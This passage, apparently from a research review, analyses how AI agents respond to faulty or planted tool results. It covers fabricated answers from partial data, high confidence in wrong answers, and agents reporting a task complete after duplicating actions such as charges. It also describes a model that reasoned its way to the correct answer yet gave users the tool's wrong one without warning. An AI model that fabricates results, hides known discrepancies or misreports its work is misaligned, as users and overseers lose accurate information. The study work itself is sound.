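In one run, the agent had to add up revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows, with no error message. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", which was 34% below the correct total of $48,750. It had correctly added the rows it received, but it had no evidence that they were all the rows. Calling this "fabrication" may be harsh, but it is just as misleading to someone who reads only the answer.

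The 38.3% probably understates how often partial data leads to a false answer. Kaynar and colleagues counted 84 runs in which the fault changed nothing, for example because the result already had only one row.

The 78.1% for refused permission is partly a product of the design, because the software stopped agents from changing the permissions on a file. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. (Whether an agent should unlock a file that somebody has locked is another matter.)

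### Accepting partial data on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues argue that the agent makes its mistake as soon as the result arrives. In what they call "silent ingestion", it accepts the partial data as valid, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on it. The rival explanation is that the agent fabricates late in a run, when repeated failures have filled the context with misleading material and it has few steps left.

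For their first piece of evidence, they group runs by how often the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed. When the fault was permanent, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one repeat, 11.9% with two, and 7.0% with three or more. This counts against the rival explanation, but it doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest, because partial data never causes a visible failure, so those runs all fall into the group with at most one repeat and raise its rate. When the fault was a refused permission or a required login, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent repeated the call.

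A second count covers only runs with partial or malformed data. In 554 of these 609 runs (91%), the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The number of retries doesn't measure how carefully agents checked the data, because a retry would have returned data with the same damage. A careful agent would have checked in another way, perhaps by counting the rows.

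The best evidence comes from a test that changed only the content of the result. On 27 tasks, the researchers interfered with the same call each time but varied what came back:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

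The share of honest failures was about the same with partial data as with a refusal, but partial data led to more false answers and fewer correct ones. This is probably because an agent that is refused the data looks for it elsewhere, while an agent given half of it treats the task as finished. DeepSeek's fabrication rate was 25% with partial data and 0% with a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 37% and 33%, so partial data does not explain most of the smallest model's fabrications.

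Kaynar and colleagues also ran the agents without written reasoning, so that they produced only actions. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed the same, at about 45.5%, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. Reasoning seems to have helped agents admit that they lacked an answer, but not to find one. Since fabrication rose under every fault, including the loud ones, reasoning must do more than help agents spot incomplete data. (An honesty instruction and a monitoring model also reduced fabrication, though neither helped much with partial data.)

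### Fault type and model

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. In their data, fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Their word for the influence of fault type, "governed", is too strong, because fault type leaves about 94% of that variance unexplained.

Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data and in about 13.5% of runs with the other faults. This nearly threefold difference can still account for only a small share of the variance, because each run either includes fabrication or doesn't. Knowing the type of fault therefore doesn't make a single run easy to predict.

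Almost all of the effect of fault type comes from partial data. The published rates imply that whether the fault is partial data explains about 5.6% of the variance. Among the other eight faults, the type explains less than 1%. It is therefore more accurate to say that partial data is unusually dangerous than to state a general rule about faults.

The ranking also changes with the outcome measured. By the same calculation, the model explains about 17% of the variance in correct answers and the fault type about 13%, so whether an agent recovers depends slightly more on the model, at least for these four models. A different selection of models could easily change the order.

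Better models may help much more with obvious failures than with partial data. DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data, but in less than 2% of runs under the other eight faults. Partial data accounted for about 22 of its 29 fabrications.

### Empty results from live services

Commercial services produce similar failures even when no experimenter introduces them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched one service for people with the seniority "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees and got 28,417 results. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", they got none. When they wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as when they gave no size. The service marked every call as successful.

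Twelve models then attempted ordinary search tasks. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with an empty result because it had used a search term that the service didn't recognise. Agents tried another term in only 11 of these runs, and none found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no matching people existed, and in 12% it made up a number. One model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a figure it can only have taken from memory.

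The agents had little chance of guessing the right term, because the documentation listed only one of the 18 accepted values. They could still have noticed that an empty result was implausible, and most answers did contain some hedging. One agent dropped the filter and got 42,619,384 rows, which shows that the people were in the data.

These rates come from tasks that Li and colleagues designed around a known trap, and two other vendors' services produced no empty results of this kind. The researchers are also affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services. But such failures also occur outside that platform. In a public collection of recorded tool responses, *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found responses marked as successful that contained error messages or lacked the expected data.

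### Loud failures and consistency

Many loud failures are temporary, and an agent can often get past them by trying again. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on 161 tasks, many involving simulated services such as email and calendars. Each call to a service failed with a probability of 0%, 20%, 40% or 60%. In 70% of these failures the agent got an error code, and in the rest the call was only delayed by two to four seconds. Three models attempted every task three times.

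Without failures, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 81% of the tasks at least once and 71% all three times. When 60% of calls failed, those shares fell to about 77% and 56.5%. Among the three models, the share of tasks passed every time fell by as much as 24 points, while the share passed at least once barely changed.

This pattern comes partly from how the two measures are calculated. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing a task, it will pass at least once in three attempts 99.9% of the time and pass all three 72.9% of the time. If tool failures lower its chance to 80%, the first figure drops only to 99.2%, but the second drops to 51.2%. For a user who runs a task once, the chance of success is the ordinary pass rate, which lies between the two.

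The scoring may also exaggerate the drop. A fifth of the score depends on the share of failing tools that the agent gets working again, and an agent automatically gets this fifth in full when no tools fail. An agent that does 70% of a task therefore scores 0.76 if no tools fail, just above the pass mark of 0.75. If some tools fail and it recovers only half of them, it scores 0.66 and fails, even if it does the task equally well.

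### When the tool reports a failure that didn't happen

A tool that changes something, such as one that charges a card, can succeed and still return an error because its reply gets lost. An agent that believes the error may repeat the action and charge the customer twice. Trusting a false report of failure is also over-reliance on a tool result.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, social media and similar work. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once, and a program counted what the services had really done. The table shows how often the action happened more than once, for six stronger models (including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) and two weaker ones, GPT-5.4-mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash:

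| What had happened | What the agent saw | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action succeeded | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| The action was still in progress and succeeded 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |

Before repeating an action that had timed out, the stronger models usually checked whether it had already happened. This worked well in the first case. In the third case, the check showed nothing because the action hadn't finished yet, so the agent sent the request again and both requests went through. GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action least often, in 25% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 68%.

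Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request may take. For example, one request may have been lost while another will go through after an hour. Until the hour is up, the agent sees the same thing in both cases. To finish the first job, it has to resend the request at some point, say after ten minutes. But then it will also resend the second request after ten minutes, and that action will happen twice.

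The stronger models duplicated 13% of the actions that they couldn't look up, compared with about 30% of the repeatable actions that they could. When they couldn't look up an action, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases. When they could, they mostly trusted the result, although the look-up couldn't show an action that was still in progress. A tool for checking can therefore make an agent less safe if the agent doesn't know what the tool can't show.

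Services can prevent most duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise and ignore a repeated request. When Li added this option to every action that needed it, four models used it in 98% of runs with a fault. Duplicates of actions still in progress fell from 61% to 9%.

In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so users would rarely learn about the duplicates. Results may also be worse with ordinary instructions. When Li removed the sentence about doing everything exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a look-up could resolve, mostly because the weaker models became less careful.

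Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, told a small Gemini model to repeat failed calls without checking first. In a task that included sending one welcome message, the model duplicated an action in 20% of runs when faults were rare and in 72% when they were common. Because it was following a bad instruction, these figures don't show how it would have behaved by itself. On a second task, recording an invoice, it duplicated actions in up to 76% of runs but still reached the right final state in at least 96%, so a test that checked only the final state would have missed most of the duplicates.

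### Well-formed results that contradict the conversation

A false result with no error message can push an agent towards a wrong action, where an error message would have made it look again. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues studied this in simulated customer service for a shop in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (August 2026). They replayed the correct steps of each task up to the point where the agent looks up an order, then replaced the result with an error message, changed the order's status, or inserted a payment method that didn't belong to the customer. They measured how likely Qwen3-8B, a small model, was to choose each possible next action at that point and at later points in the replay.

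The error message changed the model's most likely action 28 times, 16 of them to looking something up again. The false status changed it 15 times, never to a look-up and nine times to an action that alters the shop's records. This makes sense because the status determines what the shop's rules allow, and an agent that believes the false status has no reason to check it.

The false payment method never changed the model's most likely action. When the correct identifier had appeared earlier in the conversation, the conversation made the false result harder to predict than the true one in 30 of 31 cases. The model's probabilities therefore reflected the conflict, but this had almost no effect on what the model would do next. The false status was not consistently harder to predict, perhaps because spotting it often means working out what the shop's rules imply.

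Xu and colleagues kept the replay on the correct path whatever the model preferred, so their results don't show how the tasks would have ended. Some of Ye and colleagues' tasks show this for larger models. In one, a user can't connect to a company network. One help article recommends installing a program, and another says the company is replacing that program. Only two of 14 models passed all three attempts. In another task, a to-do list contains items due on days that the calendar shows as fully booked, and no model passed any attempt. To pass these tasks, an agent must both notice the conflict and find a good solution, so an agent that failed may still have noticed the conflict.

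## Measurements of how confident agents are and sound

An agent can have good evidence that a result is wrong and still present it as fact. In the chair example, the model's internal activity might differ depending on whether the currency service returned 1.17 or 1.71 dollars, and the model might write in its reasoning that 1.71 looks high. It might still state 95% confidence in its total and tell the manager only that the chairs will cost $5,814. Researchers measure internal activity, written reasoning, stated confidence and the final message separately, and the four often don't match. Signs of trouble are fairly common inside an agent but rarely appear in what its user reads.

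### What a probe can find in the activations

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. To find out what information they contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations and predicts something about the text. A linear probe just multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If such a simple probe predicts accurately, the information must be fairly easy to extract.

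Yang and colleagues trained linear probes to tell correct results from corrupted ones, using the activations of three models that had just received their first result from a code interpreter. The probes were almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. Yet in the main experiment, the same models adopted between a fifth and just over half of the plausible wrong results.

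A probe can use any difference between the two sets of results, including differences unrelated to truth, so its success doesn't show that the models represented the wrong results as false and used them anyway. In the main arithmetic experiment, for example, half of the wrong results had a flipped sign. The correct answers for remainders, logarithms and powers were always positive, so a probe that detected only minus signs would catch half of the errors in those problems with no false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.75.

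The probes must have picked up something else to get from 0.75 to 0.99, but that could also be superficial. For example, the sum of 12.345 and 6.789 is 19.134, which has three decimals, while multiplying that sum by an error factor of 1.083 gives 20.722122. If the interpreter printed all six decimals, a probe could flag the number without any information about the correct sum. If the code printed the problem next to the answer, the problem would come back changed too.

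If the activations do reflect a mismatch between the result and the model's own rough estimate, that is closer to knowing that the result is false. But the same mismatch would appear if the estimate were wrong, and with an ordinary interpreter, a mismatch would usually mean that it was.

A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. The experimenters train the probe on labels that the model never sees, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same pattern when it chooses its answer. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. When Yang and colleagues did this, it generally reduced adoption, though with side effects at high strength. The pattern therefore has some influence on behaviour, but it could still represent that a number looks odd rather than that it is false. Such a signal may also have very little effect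 by itself, as with the false payment method in Xu and colleagues' customer service experiment.

### What agents write in their reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues took runs in which an agent had adopted a plausible wrong result, and used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to check whether the agent explicitly stated in its final reasoning that a tool result was wrong, suspicious or in conflict with something else. They also used it to check whether the correct answer appeared anywhere and whether the final answer warned the user.

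| Model | Tool | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the correct answer | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | Code | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | Code | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Code | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Code | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | Search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | Search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
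| GPT-5.4-mini | Search | 14.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Search | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Search | 62.8% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Search | 18.1% | 19.0% | 0% |

The most striking result is that in 259 of 355 runs with code, Qwen3-30B wrote the correct answer in its final reasoning and then gave the user the interpreter's wrong one. Lack of arithmetic ability can't explain this. The instruction to use the tool may explain part of it, since the model could have taken it to mean that the user wanted the tool's number. Even so, it could have mentioned the discrepancy, but it didn't in any of these runs.

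The low figures for the GPT models don't show that those models noticed less. Qwen's full reasoning is available, but OpenAI and Google provide at most a summary, which could easily leave out a passing doubt, and often provide nothing. Flash-Lite adopted a wrong search result in 519 runs, and only 43 of those had a readable summary. For the interpreter, the two Gemini models had eight readable summaries between them, too few to include in the table.

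The conflict label also covers remarks about rounding, formatting and failed code, as well as doubts about the answer. When three people labelled a sample of Qwen's search reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed with the majority 88% of the time, but the majority saw no conflict in about one in six of the cases where it reported one. The true rates for search are therefore probably somewhat lower. This check didn't include the code runs.

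More importantly, the table covers only failures, so it leaves out runs in which the agent doubted the interpreter and then rejected its answer. Qwen3-235B with thinking adopted the wrong number in just 19% of its code runs, and similar doubts may well have prevented the error in many of the others. The table shows that doubt isn't always enough to prevent an error, but it doesn't show that doubt never helps.

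Nearly all of the 14 models also called the interpreter more often when its results were wrong, which suggests that many agents detected a problem, even where no reasoning is available to read. But an agent that ran the same code again got the same wrong number, and could easily have mistaken this for confirmation.

### Confidence with search and with code

In their pilot, Xuan and colleagues asked one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for its confidence in its answers under three set-ups. The model answered from memory, with a tool that the prompt allowed it to use, or with a tool after reinforcement learning had trained it to use one. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics.

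Their measure was the mean confidence on wrong answers, taken over the set $W$ of questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups. With $q_i$ as the stated confidence in its answer to question $i$, this is

$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} q_i$$

The set-ups need to be compared on the same questions. A tool helps an agent answer some questions correctly, so the remaining mistakes would otherwise come from a different and probably harder set.

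| Questions | Tool | Confidence on wrong answers: no tool | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training | Accuracy in the three set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 15.5 / 34.3 / 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 18.7 / 22.4 / 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12.2 / 4.4 / 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 15.7 / 5.8 / 19.8% |
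| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63.4 / 48.6 / 77.0% |

Natural Questions is a set of factual questions, and AIME is an American mathematics competition. With search, the model became more confident in its mistakes, and with code it became less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues call this a "confidence dichotomy".

Even after the drop with code, the model was severely overconfident. On AIME 2024 it solved 18.2% of the problems after training, so a well-calibrated agent would have stated an average confidence of 18.2%, and no more than that on its mistakes. The trained model stated 86.8%. Its ECE was about 0.69 on both AIME sets, almost the same as the 0.70 of the trained search agent on HotpotQA. Its AUROC on AIME 2024 was 0.49, so its confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the easier MATH-500, its ECE was only about 0.15. Question difficulty therefore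 seems to affect calibration at least as much as the kind of tool does.

The pilot doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tool either. On Natural Questions, adding the search tool by prompt raised confidence by 0.022, and training raised it by a further 0.047, so about two-thirds of the rise came with training. The researchers also used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. Before it had any tool, the model was already more confident in its wrong answers to mathematics questions than to factual ones, so its confidence in mathematics had more room to fall. The pilot tested only one 3-billion-parameter model with working tools, so it can't show how a larger model's confidence responds to a faulty tool.

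Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. Bad code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may treat the search itself as sufficient checking. The accuracy figures give this some support. The model solved fewer problems when it was first given an interpreter through a prompt, and a model that sees its code keep failing has reason to be less sure. A direct test would compare the model's confidence in runs with and without error messages.

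*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a different explanation, that an agent tends to justify an action it has committed to instead of criticising it. Its evidence is that stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three prompting methods it compared. Both explanations could be true. The tendency to justify actions could explain why agents are overconfident in general, but not why code would lower confidence while search raises it.

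### Search agents built on stronger models

Overconfidence with search isn't limited to small models. *Look It Up* (2025) compared four commercial models with and without web search, on the part of its question set that it calls static:

| Model | ECE without search | ECE with search | Brier score without search | Brier score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
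| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

All four models were reasonably well calibrated when they answered from memory. Their calibration got worse when they could search, even though their accuracy improved overall. With search, every Brier score is above 0.25, the score a model would get by stating 50% every time. Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.41 but an ECE of only 0.21, so its confidence must have been far off on some answers, not just slightly too high on all of them.

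This is also a problem for developers who want an agent to search only when it is unsure. *Look It Up* concludes that stated confidence becomes a less reliable signal for deciding when to search once search is available.

The gap between agents' confidence and their accuracy is larger on harder questions. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested web agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are difficult to find online. The most accurate agent, built on DeepSeek-V3.1, was right on 53% of the answers it gave with 90% to 94% confidence. Higher confidence still indicated higher accuracy. Almost no answers below 70% confidence were right, while accuracy above 95% confidence was more than double the overall average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which got about 30% of all the questions right, that means more than 60%. Users therefore have reason to trust an answer with over 95% confidence more than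 one with 80%, but not to treat either figure as the actual chance that the answer is right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* reaches the same conclusion about the agents it tested.

Asking agents to state their confidence didn't seem to change their performance. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.49% when it had to state its confidence, close to its official score of 30.0%.

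A better search tool can make an agent look better calibrated without making it any better at judging its answers. Xuan and colleagues' trained search agent, on the same 3-billion-parameter model, answered 1,000 short factual questions using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and got 35% right, with an ECE of 0.61. With a commercial web search service instead, it got 76% right and its ECE fell to about 0.2. If the agent was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or at least 95% in both cases. Its ECE therefore fell because more of its answers were right, while its confidence hardly changed. If the search service returned worse results, the agent would presumably still report about 95% confidence.

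*DualStake* (2026) notes that calibration in research agents has received relatively little attention, and that earlier work mostly asks for confidence only after the agent has finished. A single confidence rating at the end can't show when the agent became overconfident. For example, an agent might be uncertain about an exchange rate when a tool returns it, but certain three steps later about a total calculated from that rate.

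### Stated confidence after a planted error

The agents in these calibration studies made their own mistakes with ordinary tools. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples of what agents state after receiving a planted error. The researchers altered search results to see what agents would come to believe. In one case, GPT-4o had to judge a false claim about which methods of abortion a New Zealand law allows. A planted passage in the style of a news agency supported the claim. GPT-4o judged the claim true and said its confidence was high.

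In another case, the agents had to find the most influential papers on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, and the search tool returned a survey that didn't exist. Qwen2.5-72B listed the survey with its supposed conference and 450 citations, and again stated high confidence. DeepSeek-V3 stated medium confidence and explained that it couldn't retrieve the original papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet told the user that the original Adam paper was missing from the search results, a useful warning that still didn't identify the fake survey.

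These cases show that an agent can be fully confident in a planted error, and that missing evidence around such an error can itself be a clue. The researchers chose them as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each response occurs.

### What agents tell the user

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents rarely warned users that a result might be wrong. Across search and code and all levels of plausibility, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong result included an explicit warning about it (5.3% for search and 1.6% for code). These totals include absurd numbers and answers to unrelated questions, so the agents can't have stayed silent only because the errors were subtle.

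Muse-Glimmer-30B accounts for most of the warnings. It warned the user in 53% of the search answers in which it adopted an error. The rate for all the other models combined was 1.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash warned the user in about 10% of such answers, and the remaining 12 models together did so in 0.7%.

Warnings can change which model looks safest. Muse adopted plausible wrong search results more often than Qwen3-30B with thinking, and far more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash. But a user is mainly at risk from errors that come without a warning. These are the counts for search, where every model attempted the same questions the same number of times:

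| Model | Answers that adopted a wrong result | Of these, without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 1,364 | 637 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 701 | 700 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 1,223 | 1,223 |

By this count Muse did better than all 13 other models. Its warnings are less useful if it often warns about correct results too, because people learn to ignore an agent that doubts everything. The published warning rates cover only answers that adopted an error, so they don't show how often Muse does this. Muse also gave no warnings in the 37 code answers that the researchers could assess, so its caution seems to be specific to search.

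Agents are similarly quiet when things go well. In the HotpotQA experiment described earlier, they mostly recovered from a wrong search result without acknowledging it. The user can therefore learn very little from an agent's silence, since the tools may have worked, or the agent may have corrected an error or adopted one.

### How agents respond to hedged claims

Agents also read web pages and reports from other agents, which express varying degrees of confidence. If they treat cautious wording as a sign that a claim is false, they will trust careless sources over careful ones.

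Zhan and colleagues tested whether models judge a claim differently depending on how certain it sounds. They wrote each claim in a hedged version ("results suggest") and a confident version ("results prove"), with the same content and nearly the same length. Five models, all from 2024, judged whether each claim was true. Overall, they rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was hedged and 6.8% when it was confident. Hedging made little difference to false claims, which the models accepted 43.1% of the time when hedged and 45.7% when confident. Zhan and colleagues call the higher rejection rate for hedged true claims "the punishment of honesty", and warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by hedging it.

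The effect is large but the evidence for it is thin. These are the error rates on true claims:

| Model | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 26.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.7% | 6.7% |

The whole difference comes from Llama and DeepSeek. The percentages are based on few claims, since 26.7% is 4 out of 15 and 6.7% is 1 out of 15. Converting all the percentages to counts shows that the models rejected 10 of 69 hedged claims and 5 of 73 confident ones in total.

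Zhan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares how many pairs changed in each direction, but they report no p-value. If Llama and DeepSeek each rejected three claims only when the claims were hedged, and no model did the reverse, all six changes are in the same direction and the p-value is 0.03. One more pair in the other direction would raise it above 0.05. They later tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on other parts of the study but not on this one. The finding is worth repeating with several hundred claims before anyone designs a system around it.

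A larger test in the same study varied the style of planted false passages. Another model rewrote them as formal prose with citations and statistics, as neutral news copy, or as informal, hedged rumour. The news version misled the agents more often than the more authoritative-sounding formal version. Excluding runs in which they declined to judge, the agents reached a wrong verdict 54.8% of the time after the news version, 42.4% after the formal version and 36.9% after the rumour. Their error rate with no planted text was 7.9%.

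The rumour's low score was probably due to something other than its hedges. The rumour style was also vague and informal, and in the paired test hedging alone barely changed how often the models accepted false claims. The agents were right to doubt the rumour, since these passages were all false, but its low score is weak evidence that doubting hedged text helps.

If agents really are less likely to accept a true statement when it is hedged, this would matter most when one agent reports to another. The receiving agent could discard a correct figure because the sub-agent called it "probably right", but would accept a wrong figure stated without a hedge. Developers would then have a reason to make sub-agents hedge less, even though users need to know when a figure is uncertain.

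### Why a confident mistake is harder to catch

A person who receives an answer from an agent has to decide whether to check it. The earlier rule for when an agent should check a result applies here too, but the manager of the shop in Chicago doesn't know the chance of an error and may have only the agent's stated confidence to judge it by.

Suppose a bad quote would cost the manager $600, and a check would take $60 worth of time and catch 95% of errors. The agent's answer is wrong. Without a search tool, the agent states 87.9% confidence, the pilot's average for wrong answers on Natural Questions. If the manager takes that literally, the chance of an error is 12.1% and a check is worth 0.121 × 0.95 × $600, or $69, so the manager checks and probably catches the mistake. With a search tool, the agent states 94.8% confidence. A check then seems worth only $30, so the manager skips it and sends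 out the bad quote.

The search tool also raised accuracy on these questions from 15.5% to 43.1% in the pilot, so the manager can reasonably check less often. But the remaining errors are more likely to get through, because they come with higher confidence than the errors the model makes without the tool. At 43.1% accuracy, the actual chance of an error is 57%, and a check is worth $324.

Real readers may well discount a stated percentage, and many agents don't give one unless asked. The manager would then judge the answer by how it sounds, and the warning rates suggest that wrong answers usually sound much like right ones.

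Sources may add to this effect. The invented survey on Adam came with a title, a conference and a citation count, and a reader who knows that models sometimes make up references could be reassured that the agent had found this one in a search. Readers can check a citation, though, and anyone who looked for that survey outside the agent's tools would not have found it. In Yang and colleagues' search experiment, the planted answers existed only in the tool's copy of each page, so a reader who opened the real page could have seen the original text. When the real page contains the mistake, opening it will only show the reader the same wrong answer.

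## Failures recorded in ordinary agent runs and deployed products

Researchers planted most of the wrong results described so far, but researchers, software developers and journalists have also recorded many agent failures that happened without any interference. In these records, as in the laboratory, agents often carry on with a mistake after receiving evidence against it. The records offer less evidence that wrong tool results cause a large share of ordinary failures, since most of the mistakes people have traced began with the agent's own decisions or with information it made up.

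### When a tool is wrong by itself

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026; not the AGENTABSTAIN team) reports the closest natural counterpart to the planted-error experiments. Its agent, built on the image-reading model Qwen3-VL-30B, answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. It could call six tools, for example to read text, detect objects or estimate depth, and these tools sometimes made mistakes. The researchers made the agent pick an answer just before and just after each call, and another model that could see the picture judged whether the tool's output was right. In 309 cases, the tool was wrong and the agent's answer before the call was right. The agent switched to a wrong answer after the call in 43 of those cases (13.9%).

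The 13.9% figure is far below the average override rates for plausible planted errors, which were 56.4% for search and 33.5% for code, but they measure different things. Planted errors are designed to contradict the right answer, while many real errors have little to do with the question. For example, a detector that misplaces a chair does no harm when the question is about the colour of a door. The agent could also compare the tool's output with the picture, whereas the agents in the main search experiment saw only evidence for the planted answer. Finally, the 13.9% covers only the agent's answer straight after the call, which it could still change later.

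Another test in the same paper supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues gave the model fake detector messages about objects known to be in a picture, then measured the probability that it would answer that the object was visible. That probability averaged 0.993 when the message said the object was present and 0.142 when it said the object was absent. So this model often denies seeing a visible object when a tool result flatly contradicts what it sees, though real tool errors are probably less direct.

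The 13.9% is a rough estimate, and Liu and colleagues treat it as one. With 309 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 18%, before allowing for mistakes by the annotator. When the researchers ran the annotator twice, the two runs disagreed on 35% of the calls about whether the output could be checked, whether it was right, or both. Even agreement would have been weak evidence of accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake twice. Of the 802 outputs it could check, the annotator marked at least 309 as wrong, so either the tools were poor or the annotator was strict about trivial faults.

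A bigger problem is that right answers also turned wrong quite often after tool calls in general. Across all 15,782 calls, the agent switched from a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time, and from a wrong answer to a right one 11.8% of the time. It therefore had the right answer before at most 88.2% of the calls, and the share of right answers that it abandoned was at least

$$\frac{0.099}{0.882} = 11.2\%$$

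If the agent started with the right answer on 70% of calls, which is close to its final accuracy, the share would be 14%. That figure includes calls where the tool was right, so 13.9% after a wrong output is not unusual. In some of the 43 changes, the agent may just have been wavering between two close options. A clearer test of misplaced trust would compare the rate after wrong outputs with the rate after correct ones.

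Other agents, such as the small Qwen agent that sorted scientific papers, copy natural errors far more often. There is no reason to expect one typical rate, because the tools, the questions and the agent's other evidence differ from case to case.

### How long runs fail

Studies of long runs cover more realistic work but provide less information about tools. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. They caught the mistake without one in only about one run in seven.

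Whether an agent noticed its mistake was a poor guide to whether it recovered. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, since a software agent can run tests that expose a fault and confirm a repair even if it never works out what it did wrong. This resembles the silent recovery from wrong search results on HotpotQA. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that feedback is the cause.

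The mistakes in this study are in the agent's own thoughts and actions. The annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time and didn't judge whether tool results were true, so an agent that reasonably believed a wrong exchange rate would have made no mistake. The study therefore shows how agents handle their own errors, but it can't show how many errors came from tools.

About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that built up gradually, and the rates above exclude them. The earlier formula for error propagation, which follows one wrong result to the final answer, fits such runs poorly. But this group could also include runs that failed because of one believable wrong tool result, since a run counts as having no first mistake if every step was reasonable on the evidence available.

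Errors also tended to cluster. In software work, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. One error probably does lead to others, but a hard task would produce a cluster of errors even if no error caused another.

In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the final step was also correct on its own. This is partly a result of the definitions, because a run with no first mistake must end on a correct step. If the 43% applies to the same set of runs, the final step was correct in about 72% of the runs that did have a first mistake, so a user who looked only at the last step would still usually miss the problem.

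Rahman and colleagues call their recovery and detection findings directional because they come from smaller samples. Language models, not the human annotators, were used to judge whether an agent had noticed its mistake, based only on what the agent wrote.

### Where the errors began

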